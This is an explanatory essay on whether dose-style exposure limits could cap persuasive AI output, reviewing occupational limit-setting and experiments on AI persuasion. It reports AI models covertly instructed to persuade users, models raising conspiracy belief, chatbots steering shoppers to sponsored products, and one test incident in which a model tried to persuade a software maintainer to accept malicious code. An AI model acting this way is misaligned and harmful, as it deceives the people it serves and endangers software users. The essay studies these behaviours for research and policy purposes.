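# Could exposure limits for persuasive AI output work like occupational dose thresholds?

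## How occupational exposure limits work

An occupational exposure limit caps how much of a hazard a worker may be exposed to in a stated period. Employers keep exposure to solvent vapour, noise and radiation below such limits, and a regulator could in principle cap the persuasive AI output that reaches a person per day or per month. Judging that idea requires some understanding of how limits are set and what protection they are meant to give. The United States is a useful example because its agencies publish their reasoning and disagree with one another.

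### Assessing the risk

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (National Research Council, 1983), which specialists call the Red Book, gives the standard account of the scientific work. The report, requested by Congress, divides risk assessment into four steps. Hazard identification determines whether an agent causes a particular harm. Dose-response assessment relates the size of the exposure to the probability of that harm. Exposure assessment establishes how much of the agent people encounter. Risk characterisation uses these findings to describe the danger, including how uncertain it is.

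*Occupational Noise Exposure* (1998), by NIOSH, the federal institute that studies workplace hazards, follows the same steps to make the case for a noise limit. Nobody doubted that loud noise damages hearing. To estimate the dose-response relation, NIOSH used hearing tests from 792 people who worked in steady noise and 380 who did not, in trades such as steelmaking, printing and quarrying. From its workplace surveys, it estimated that about 4.1 million production workers, out of 24.2 million in the industries covered, were exposed to noise at or above 85 dBA (decibels on a scale weighted to human hearing). It also estimated that 40 years at a daily average of 85 dBA would leave about 8% of workers with a hearing impairment they would not otherwise have had (95% confidence interval: 2.3% to 16.6%).

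Those hearing tests date from 1968 to 1971. NIOSH went back to them in the 1990s because American workers had since started wearing hearing protectors, which would confound any new study of how noise affects hearing.

The Red Book committee separated risk assessment from risk management, in which officials weigh the assessment against engineering, cost and politics and choose a rule. It acknowledged that assessment also involves policy choices, because at many points the evidence is incomplete and the assessor has to infer the rest, for instance by choosing a mathematical model to extrapolate from high doses to low ones.

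### From the evidence to a number

Setting a limit starts with an endpoint, the harmful effect that the limit should prevent. One hazard can have several endpoints. *Requirements for occupational exposure limits in psychosocial risk assessment* (Pauli, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of acrylamide, a chemical in the grout that tunnel builders use. Experts derived one limit for it from nerve damage and different ones from cancer.

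The nearest precedent for a limit on persuasion is probably the proposal to set exposure limits for psychosocial hazards at work, such as heavy demands combined with little control over the job. In that paper, Pauli and colleagues ask whether such limits could work for hazards that no instrument can sample from the air. They think these hazards differ less from chemicals than people suppose, since harm from chemicals also has complex causes and curved dose-response relations. Earlier attempts at such limits used burnout or depression as the endpoint. Pauli and colleagues want to use earlier, reversible signs, such as a drop in alertness or mood, because a limit derived from an illness comes too late to prevent it.

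Once they have an endpoint, toxicologists look for the no-effect level (NOAEL, for no-observed-adverse-effect level), the highest tested dose at which they observed no harmful effect. Suppose a laboratory exposes groups of rats to a vapour at 10, 50 and 250 parts per million (ppm) and finds liver damage only at 250 ppm. The no-effect level is then 50 ppm. The true boundary could lie anywhere between 50 and 250 ppm, or below 50 if the groups were too small to reveal a rare effect, so the figure depends partly on the doses and group sizes the laboratory chose. If every tested dose does harm, toxicologists can start from the lowest one. As far as Pauli and colleagues know, nobody has established a no-effect level for psychosocial hazards.

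The next operation is a division. Toxicologists divide the no-effect level by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the experiment could not settle. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* describes the usual practice: a factor of 10 because people differ from one another, and another factor of 10 because the test animals were not people. For the imaginary vapour,

limit = 50 ppm / (10 × 10) = 0.5 ppm.

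Weak evidence or an especially susceptible population calls for a larger divisor. The starting dose rarely comes from a single experiment. Maurer, Alexander and colleagues at ExxonMobil call this dose the point of departure in *An interdisciplinary framework for derivation of occupational exposure limits* (2022). They reach it only after framing the problem, reviewing the literature and weighing the studies against each other.

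An exposure limit depends heavily on the divisors used to set it, called uncertainty factors. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* compares the limits that three expert groups recommended for the gas. The groups had read nearly the same studies and largely agreed on how to interpret each one, but their limits differed substantially because they applied different uncertainty factors. For carbon nanotubes, the highest current recommendation is fifty times the lowest, according to *A Tractable Method for Measuring Nanomaterial Risk Using Bayesian Networks*.

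The procedure assumes a threshold model, in which the added risk is zero up to a certain dose and rises beyond it. Under the linear no-threshold model, any dose adds risk in proportion to its size. If 100 units of exposure give cancer to one person in 100, one unit gives it to one in 10,000. No dose is then completely safe, so whoever sets the limit has to decide how much risk to accept. Studies seldom include doses low enough to tell the two models apart. The Red Book committee therefore favoured written guidelines in which agencies commit in advance to choices such as which model to use, though that choice remains politically contested for radiation and carcinogens.

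NIOSH's noise limit also rests on an accepted risk, although its analysts did not assume that risk rises in a straight line with exposure and found that curves fitted the data better. To set the limit, the institute had to choose the degree of hearing loss that counts as impairment, called the "fence", and the share of workers it would tolerate exceeding it. It counted an average loss of more than 25 decibels across four test frequencies as impairment.

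### Averages, short spells and ceilings

Most limits for airborne chemicals are time-weighted averages. The employer multiplies each concentration by the hours the worker spends in it, adds the products and divides by eight, the length of a standard shift. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2016) illustrates this with a substance whose limit is 100 ppm and a worker who spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 and four at 50:

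(2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) / 8 = 81.25 ppm.

The shift is lawful, because the quieter six hours offset the two above 100.

An eight-hour average alone would also permit exposure at eight times the limit for one hour if the air were clean for the other seven. This would poorly protect workers from an agent that irritates the lungs or makes them too drowsy to climb a ladder. A short-term limit therefore caps the average over a shorter period, usually 15 minutes, at a figure above the eight-hour limit. The *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* from ACGIH, an American association of industrial hygienists, allows exposure between the two limits no more than four times a day, with at least an hour between spells. Many substances have no short-term limit. For those, ACGIH's rule of thumb is that exposure may exceed three times the eight-hour limit only in such brief spells and may never exceed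 five times that limit as a 15-minute average.

A ceiling is stricter still, because the concentration must never exceed it. Ceilings suit fast-acting substances. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, sets a ceiling of 1 ppm for chlorine. If no instrument can take an instantaneous reading, OSHA uses a 15-minute average instead.

OSHA's rule for the solvent benzene, published as *Benzene* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), sets an eight-hour average limit of 1 ppm and a short-term limit of 5 ppm. At a steady 5 ppm, a worker would use up the whole day's average in 96 minutes. The rule also sets an action level of 0.5 ppm. Exposure at the action level is permitted, but the employer must repeat the air measurements at least once a year and offer annual medical examinations to anyone exposed at that level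 for 30 or more days a year. The measurements must fall within 25% of the true concentration, with 95% confidence.

### Binding limits, advisory limits and what they promise

Employers must legally comply with OSHA's permissible exposure limits. NIOSH's recommended exposure limits are advisory, and the institute sends them to OSHA to inform future rules. ACGIH publishes threshold limit values for trained hygienists and does not want governments to adopt them as law without further analysis. Its committees consider only health, not whether an industry could afford or technically meet a limit, according to an ACGIH policy statement reprinted in OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*.

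Most of OSHA's binding limits for air contaminants began as expert advice. They are ACGIH's values from 1968, which an older federal rule for government contractors had copied. OSHA adopted that rule soon after Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. Most of the limits have not changed since, even where experts have since revised their advice, and OSHA has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 agents since 1970. OSHA describes many of its limits as outdated and inadequate, and it recommends that employers consider the advisory figures, which it prints alongside the binding ones.

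None of these bodies promises safety to everyone. ACGIH's values describe conditions that it believes "nearly all workers" can be exposed to day after day for a working life without harm. NOAA, a US science agency that advises on chemical spills, describes these workers as "healthy adult workers". Some people will suffer at or below the limit, for reasons that ACGIH says include age, genes, smoking, medicines, existing illness and earlier exposures that sensitised them. ACGIH warns readers not to treat the values as a fine line between safe and dangerous. It also rules out using them for community air pollution or continuous exposure, since they assume an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week. That restriction matters for chatbots because people can use them at home and at any hour.

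Noise limits protect fewer workers than "nearly all" suggests. NIOSH estimates that the excess risk of hearing impairment over 40 years is 8% at its own recommended limit of 85 dBA and 25% at OSHA's binding limit of 90 dBA.

### The same shift under two noise rules

Hygienists express noise dose as the percentage of a day's allowance that a worker has used:

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ)

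Each C is the time spent at one sound level, and each T is the time the rule allows at that level. A dose of 100% is the full allowance. (OSHA treats mixtures of vapours in a similar way, dividing each concentration by its own limit and adding the fractions.)

Two choices fix every T. The first is the level allowed for a full eight hours. The second is the exchange rate, the rise in decibels that halves the allowed time. OSHA's rule, in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, starts from 90 dBA and has an exchange rate of 5 decibels, which gives the formula that AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time* prints for a sound level L:

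T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5) hours

NIOSH starts from 85 dBA and halves the time for every 3 decibels:

T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3) hours

A worker who spends two hours at 95 dBA and six hours at 90 dBA receives a dose of 2/4 + 6/8 = 1.25, or 125%, under OSHA's rule. Under NIOSH's rule, with the times in minutes, the dose is 120/47.6 + 360/151.2, or about 4.9 (490%).

| | OSHA (binding) | NIOSH (advisory) |
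|---|---|---|
| Level allowed for 8 hours | 90 dBA | 85 dBA |
| Exchange rate | 5 dB | 3 dB |
| Time allowed at 95 dBA | 4 h | 47 min 37 s |
| Time allowed at 90 dBA | 8 h | 2 h 31 min |
| Dose for the shift | 125% | about 490% |
| Shift as an 8-hour average | 91.6 dBA | 91.9 dBA |

In the last row, the two doses convert back to eight-hour averages that differ by only a third of a decibel. OSHA and NIOSH therefore nearly agree on how loud the shift was, but they disagree on how much noise a worker should have to take. The shift modestly exceeds OSHA's limit, but it uses up nearly five days' allowance under NIOSH's. If the worker spent those two hours somewhere quiet instead, the shift would be lawful under OSHA's rule, with a dose of 75%, but would still exceed NIOSH's limit, with a dose of 238%.

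The starting level and the exchange rate both contribute to the difference. The original shift's dose would be 154% if OSHA kept its 90 dBA starting level and adopted the 3-decibel exchange rate, and 250% if it kept its 5-decibel rate and lowered the starting level to 85 dBA. The exchange rate has the larger effect at high noise levels. At 115 dBA, OSHA's rule allows 15 minutes of exposure and NIOSH's allows 28 seconds.

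The 3-decibel rate is based on the physical fact that a rise of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, and on the hypothesis that equal energy does equal damage however it is spread over the day. The 5-decibel rate assumes that work noise has interruptions in which the ear partly recovers, so the damage is less than the total energy would suggest. NIOSH recommended the 5-decibel rate in 1972, on limited data, but later changed its recommendation. By its account, an expert committee published elaborate criteria in the 1960s for noise with evenly spaced breaks, other people simplified them, and in 1969 the Department of Labor dropped the special provisions for interrupted noise and kept the 5-decibel rate for all noise. Some animal experiments show recovery in quiet periods, but factory breaks are less quiet and less regular, and NIOSH concluded that the 5-decibel rate gives too little protection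 in most conditions.

The choice of endpoint also affects the arithmetic. NIOSH cites a 1973 analysis in which the 3-decibel rate best protected hearing at 4,000 hertz, a frequency that helps people follow speech in a noisy room, while the 5-decibel rate was a good compromise for protecting only the middle frequencies. Two hours at 95 dBA can therefore use up half a day's allowance or two and a half days' allowance, depending in part on which frequencies the regulator chose to protect.

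## Which effect of persuasion a limit would prevent

Hearing loss never benefits a worker, though regulators may disagree about how much of it to tolerate. A limit on persuasive AI output would also need a specific effect to prevent, and a changed mind is not in itself an injury. People change their minds whenever they learn something, and they are often glad they did.

A regulator could choose among at least five effects to prevent: any change of opinion, a false belief, an action against the person's own interest, emotional dependence on a chatbot, and a loss of independent judgement. Researchers have measured something close to each.

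### Changed opinions

Opinion change is the easiest effect to measure. Researchers ask people for their views before and after a conversation with an AI, and measure the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion between them and a group that talked about something else. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) assigned about three quarters of 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six popular models and the rest to chat about travel. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people in them said the chatbot had changed their views.

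If any opinion change counted as harm, all of those people would count as harmed, including anyone who had simply learned how ranked-choice voting works. The same endpoint would miss a person whom a chatbot had talked into keeping a view they were about to give up. It would also register very little when the harm is collective. For example, the language models in the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) slightly shifted the slant of the social media posts they edited.

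The best-studied case of persuasion that does people good is talking them out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person, and belief fell by about 20%. In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study, which is a journal's warning of a possibly serious problem. According to Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), the problem was a data error that the researchers had found themselves, and they say the main result held when they recalculated it.

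Later experiments had similar results. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested such dialogues on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The dialogues lowered confidence in those claims more than simply stating that the claim was wrong, and confidence fell most among the firmest believers. The AI Trials Observatory, by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (November 2026), reports an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

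The size of a fall of 0.45 standard deviations, in points on the belief scale, depends on which standard deviation is used. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), the standard deviation of belief ratings was 15.6 points before the standard dialogue and 24.6 points after it. The first figure was smaller because only people in the upper half of the scale could take part. The fall would be about 7 points using the standard deviation from before the dialogue and 11 using the one from after.

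*Just the Facts* also traces the drop in belief to the facts the AI presents. Facts drive attitude change in political persuasion too, so a regulator could not block a separate harmful mechanism and leave the helpful one. A cap on all opinion change would restrict the correction of errors as much as it restricts propaganda.

### False beliefs

Choosing false belief as the endpoint would solve that problem. Researchers could ask people how confident they are in claims that fact-checkers have settled, and count only changes that move people away from the truth.

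Such movement is easy to produce. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. A version of the model without its safety guardrails raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy, and trusted AI more afterwards, so a regulator could not rely on user complaints to find the harm.

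Instructing the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. That result favours rules about content over limits on exposure, because a limit based on time or messages would count ten minutes with the model as the same exposure with or without that instruction. Chlorine is different because ten minutes of exposure at a given concentration has the same effect whoever released it.

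False belief is a realistic worry even when nobody sets out to deceive. The University of Oxford reports that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate, and McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when it is badly wrong. But a limit based on false belief would not cover a chatbot that persuades by selecting true facts. It would also leave out most political argument, since a fact-checker can't rate the view that seats in parliament should match how people vote as true or false. And it would count harmless errors, such as a wrong date for a battle, unless the regulator also judged which errors matter.

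### Actions against a person's interest

A third possibility is to base the limit on what people do, especially with their money, rather than on what they think. The Commonplace (2026), a research newsletter, summarises two experiments by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro with 2,012 people. Chatbots steered shoppers to sponsored products at nearly three times the rate of traditional search. Few shoppers noticed, and a "Sponsored" label did little to help.

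The researchers had chosen at random which products to tag as sponsored, so the extra purchases came from the steering and not from any advantage of the products. The random choice also meant that the sponsored products were no worse on average than the others, and many of the shoppers may have lost nothing. To show harm, a regulator would need evidence that the shoppers paid more or got something that suited them less.

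People's interests are even harder to define outside shopping. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors end up with less money, but few people would call that an injury. Persuasion can also lead people to do things that mainly harm others. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own testing in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such code would mainly harm the software's users.

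*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that a limit derived from opinion change would also reduce unwanted actions. A regulator might hope it would, because opinions are easier to measure than actions. The paper reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered topics such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with the AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

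The researchers measured support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. They counted a signature only if the participant opened a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the campaign and clicked to sign.

| | Study 1 (September 2025) | Study 2 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Conditions compared | 15 (five models, three kinds of conversation) | 8 persuasion strategies |
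| Effect on signing | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Effect on choosing the campaign's charity over an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Correlation between effects on support and on signing | 0.05 (p = 0.85) | 0.18 (p = 0.68) |
| Correlation between self-reported learning and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between self-reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

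The AI thus changed both attitudes and behaviour, but the conditions that most changed attitudes were not those that most changed behaviour. In the second study, the AI's strategies included stirring up emotion, helping the person plan when and how to act, leading them through a series of growing commitments, and supplying facts about the issue. The factual strategy was among the best at raising support for a petition but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others had the largest, at 23.7 points.

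The correlations are weak evidence. They compare conditions rather than people, so they don't show whether the people who became more favorable to a petition were the ones who signed it. They are also imprecise, because the first study has only fifteen data points and the second has eight. The usual 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first study and from about −0.60 to 0.78 in the second. The comparison was exploratory in the first study but preregistered in the second. The strategies also differed so little in their effect on signing that there was little variation for attitudes to predict.

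Some of the eight strategies produced no significant change in attitude, yet every one of them raised signing by at least 16 points. A regulator that measured only attitudes would have recorded no effect from those strategies and might have set its no-effect level there. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had.

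A limit on attitude change would therefore restrict conversations full of information the most and leave mobilisation largely unrestricted. A regulator could set a separate limit for each effect, as experts have done for acrylamide. The regulator would first have to decide when mobilisation is harmful, since a person who signs a petition they already agreed with has acted on their own opinion. Signing also took little effort, and the participants were paid for their attention, so the figures provide little evidence about more demanding actions.

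### Dependence and independent judgement

Emotional dependence comes closest to an occupational illness, because most people would recognise it as bad for the person who has it. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and records of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The experiment randomly varied how the chatbot communicated and what people talked to it about, but none of the conditions had an overall effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up with worse psychosocial outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

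Dependence has a more basic defect as an endpoint for persuasion, because the two can occur separately. A person can grow dependent on a chatbot that never argues for anything, and the petition signers were persuaded after only seven minutes with an AI. Attachment is a concern with relationship-seeking AI, which invites a personal bond. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) links such AI to people wanting more of its company while enjoying it less. But a limit designed to prevent attachment would protect against persuasion only incidentally.

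Loss of independent judgement is a better candidate for the effect a limit would prevent. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

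A regulator could count how often people raise objections, or how often they check a claim when they can. A decline in either would resemble the early, reversible signs that Pauli and colleagues want to use for psychosocial hazards, since a person might stop arguing back well before believing anything harmful. But people also stop arguing when the other side is right. These counts would not distinguish deferring to a good doctor from deferring to a confident chatbot, and they would miss someone who argued hard and was still misled. Tomaino's result also complicates the use of disclosure as a safeguard, because telling people they were talking to an AI lowered their resistance.

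### Persuasion and manipulation

All five endpoints share a problem, because fair and unfair means can produce the same change in a person. Researchers therefore try to distinguish persuasion from manipulation by the means used. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Other researchers use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at a belief or an action, which includes manipulation, but they also define manipulation by how it works.

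The distinction is hard to apply to the petition experiments. An AI can lead someone from shared values to a firm pledge without saying anything false, but the pledge is not a reason to support the cause. An AI that supplies accurate facts while hiding its purpose gives people reasons they can examine, but deceives them about why it is offering those reasons. Two inspectors could easily disagree about how to classify the same transcript.

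Even a reliable count of manipulative moves might not indicate how much harm they do. *Can AI Subtly Manipulate Your Decisions?*, by SuanNi, summarises a 2026 Google DeepMind study of more than 10,000 people in three countries. In that study, more frequent manipulation did not guarantee more success, and the effects varied greatly with the setting and the region.

Manipulation also describes what the AI did rather than its effect on the person, so it is poorly suited to be an endpoint. It suits a prohibition better, because an exposure limit would permit some deception each day, which would be as odd as permitting some fraud. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI.

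### Views after deliberation

*DeliberationBench* starts instead from how people's opinions change when the conditions for forming them are good. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Hewitt and colleagues used four such American polls, covering 65 proposals on voting, climate, taxes, benefits and the design of chatbots. They compared the average shift in opinion on each proposal with the shift after conversations with AI.

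The two sets of shifts were positively correlated, both for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for those on other political issues (p = 0.02), but not in the group that had talked about travel. The six models differed little in their effects. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after deliberation in the original polls, but did not narrow after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

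A regulator could try to define an adverse effect as a shift away from the deliberated view. But the benchmark rates a model's influence across many questions and many people, so it cannot show whether a single user's shift is adverse. That user may move against the average for good reasons, as some participants in any deliberative poll do. The benchmark's correlation with the polls also does not measure how far people move. If a model moved everyone four times as far in the same directions, the correlation would be the same, although a dose limit would have to treat the two cases very differently.

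The benchmark also covers only questions that someone has recently put to a deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last poll on it, and all their data come from the United States. They acknowledge that the experts who write the briefing material cannot be free of bias, and that an AI could sometimes inform people better than the poll did, which would make departing from the poll's result an improvement. They advise against training models to match the benchmark. The benchmark measures attitudes, so a model could match the polls closely and still be very good at getting people to act.

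The benchmark is more useful for auditing models. A regulator could investigate a model that moved people away from the deliberated view, particularly if the shift profited the company that made the model. To cap an individual's exposure, the regulator would need a narrower endpoint. The most defensible endpoints are probably a false belief about a settled fact and a measurable loss of money, because the people affected would agree they had been harmed.

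## Measuring the dose of persuasion

A hygienist calculates a worker's exposure to solvent vapour by multiplying its concentration in the air by the time the worker spent breathing it. For AI output, the time could be the minutes a person spends with a chatbot, but concentration has no obvious equivalent. If it were the number of factual claims the chatbot makes per minute, the dose would be the total number of claims that reach the person. A regulator could instead count only the minutes, or count messages, persuasive conversations or words of argument, or measure how far the person's views have moved. Which of two conversations was the larger dose often depends on the unit chosen.

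### Minutes, messages and conversations

Minutes and messages are the easiest units to collect because a chatbot company can take them straight from its logs. But they measure persuasion poorly because they cover all chatbot use, so an hour spent fixing a spreadsheet counts as much as an hour of political argument.

A field experiment shows how large that error can be. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Over eight weeks, it did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The group sent about as many messages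 as people with an unmodified chatbot, so a limit based on message counts would have recorded about the same dose for both.

Participants also received a smaller dose than the researchers intended. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic at least once. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Occupational hygienists have the same problem with vapours, so they sample the air a worker breathes rather than relying on how much solvent the factory used.

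Counting only persuasive conversations would exclude the spreadsheet conversations, but it would still treat a passing remark and a long debate as equal. In the covert conversations, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the experiment, where the median was 212 words.

The number of persuasive conversations also did not predict who changed their mind. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to estimate how many openings for persuasion each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most estimated openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet the covert instruction did not shift their views any further. This is weak evidence against using persuasive conversations as the unit of dose, because the groups differed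 by only about one conversation and the margin of error is wide enough to include a difference as large as the average effect.

### Words and claims

Much of the case for counting claims comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model instructed to argue for a position, and the researchers measured the persuasive effect on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns.

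Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than its message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so a limit that counted only conversations would leave out a good deal of persuasion. They don't show how much of the gain came from the exchange itself, because a conversation of seven replies usually contains more than 200 words.

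The researchers also randomly varied the model's instructions. One version told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others asked it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, listen at length before arguing, or supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts had the largest effect, 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. The instructions to appeal to moral values and to listen first did worse than the plain one.

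To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations and found 466,769. They call the number per conversation "information density", but it is a total, so it is closer to a dose than a concentration. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

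The evidence that claims matter is good, but it doesn't show that each claim causes 0.30 points of change. The researchers assigned instructions at random, and an instruction that produces more claims may also change the length or tone of the replies. Across instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. In the 500 conversations that were likely the most persuasive, according to a statistical model, the AI made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across the whole study, it averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

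The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the source of the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive. A regulator who wanted to prevent false beliefs could count only the inaccurate claims, but that count would poorly measure how strongly a conversation moves opinion.

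Claims are also the wrong unit for some kinds of influence, such as flattery, emotional appeals and the selective omission of facts. In the petition experiments, the factual strategy was the least effective at getting signatures.

### An AI held to human speed

The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* come closest to testing the rate of output. In 18,978 conversations, people discussed an issue by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI moved opinion by about 13.9 points, members of the public by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and had chosen and researched the issues in advance.

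The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. To try to close this gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They also made a version of the AI write replies of about human length and wait an average of 92 seconds before sending them.

Coaching did not significantly increase the debaters' effect, which was 9.7 points afterwards. Holding the AI to human speed and length removed its advantage over them, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The table shows how the AI's conversations would measure in different units, with and without the constraint. The word totals and waiting times were calculated by multiplying the reported averages.

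| Measure, per conversation | Ordinary AI | AI at human speed and length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 6.5 | 6.4 | −2% |
| Time spent waiting for replies | A few seconds | About 10 minutes | Much longer |
| Words of AI output | About 1,900 | About 350 | −82% |
| Factual claims | About 37 | About 12 | −68% |
| Effect on opinion | About 13.9 points | About 9.7 points | −30% |

The two versions would count as equal doses under a limit on messages. A limit on minutes would include the ten minutes of waiting, so the weaker version could count as the larger dose. Counting words or claims ranks the two versions correctly, but both counts fell much more than the effect did.

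The experiment does not show whether rate of output is the right measure of strength. The constraint made replies both shorter and slower while the number of turns stayed the same, so claims per minute and claims per conversation fell together. Researchers could separate the two by having an AI send full-length replies slowly, or short replies quickly over many more turns. If persuasion depends on the total number of claims, regulators who slowed a chatbot down would only delay the dose. But if long, fast replies work because they leave people little time to think of objections, a speed limit could reduce persuasion without withholding any information.

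Some evidence supports using the total number of claims as the measure of dose. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Participants also rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker and felt they learned less from it. These two ratings fell nearly twice as far as those for enjoyment and feeling understood.

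The debaters, however, were as persuasive as the constrained AI with fewer than half as many claims. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five, while the constrained AI made about 12. A claim from a debater thus seems to have moved people more than a claim from an AI writing at the same pace, and a limit that counted every claim equally would not account for that difference.

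The experiment also showed a practical difficulty with length limits. Some models overshot their word targets and others undershot them, so the researchers had to reset each model's target every day to make its average over the whole experiment match the intended length.

### Differences in potency

Regulators set separate limits for benzene and chlorine because equal amounts do different harm. AI models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second, from November 2025, four models argued against people's views on raising the minimum wage or on lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the rest used the *Levers* experiments' instruction to supply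 facts. The effects below are in percentage points, on a yes-or-no measure of support for the policy.

| Model | Overall effect | Plain instruction | Instruction to supply facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The margins of error are wide, but the models' overall effects ranked in the same order on both issues. A regulator could use the overall figures as weights, so that an hour with Grok 4 would count as 38 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

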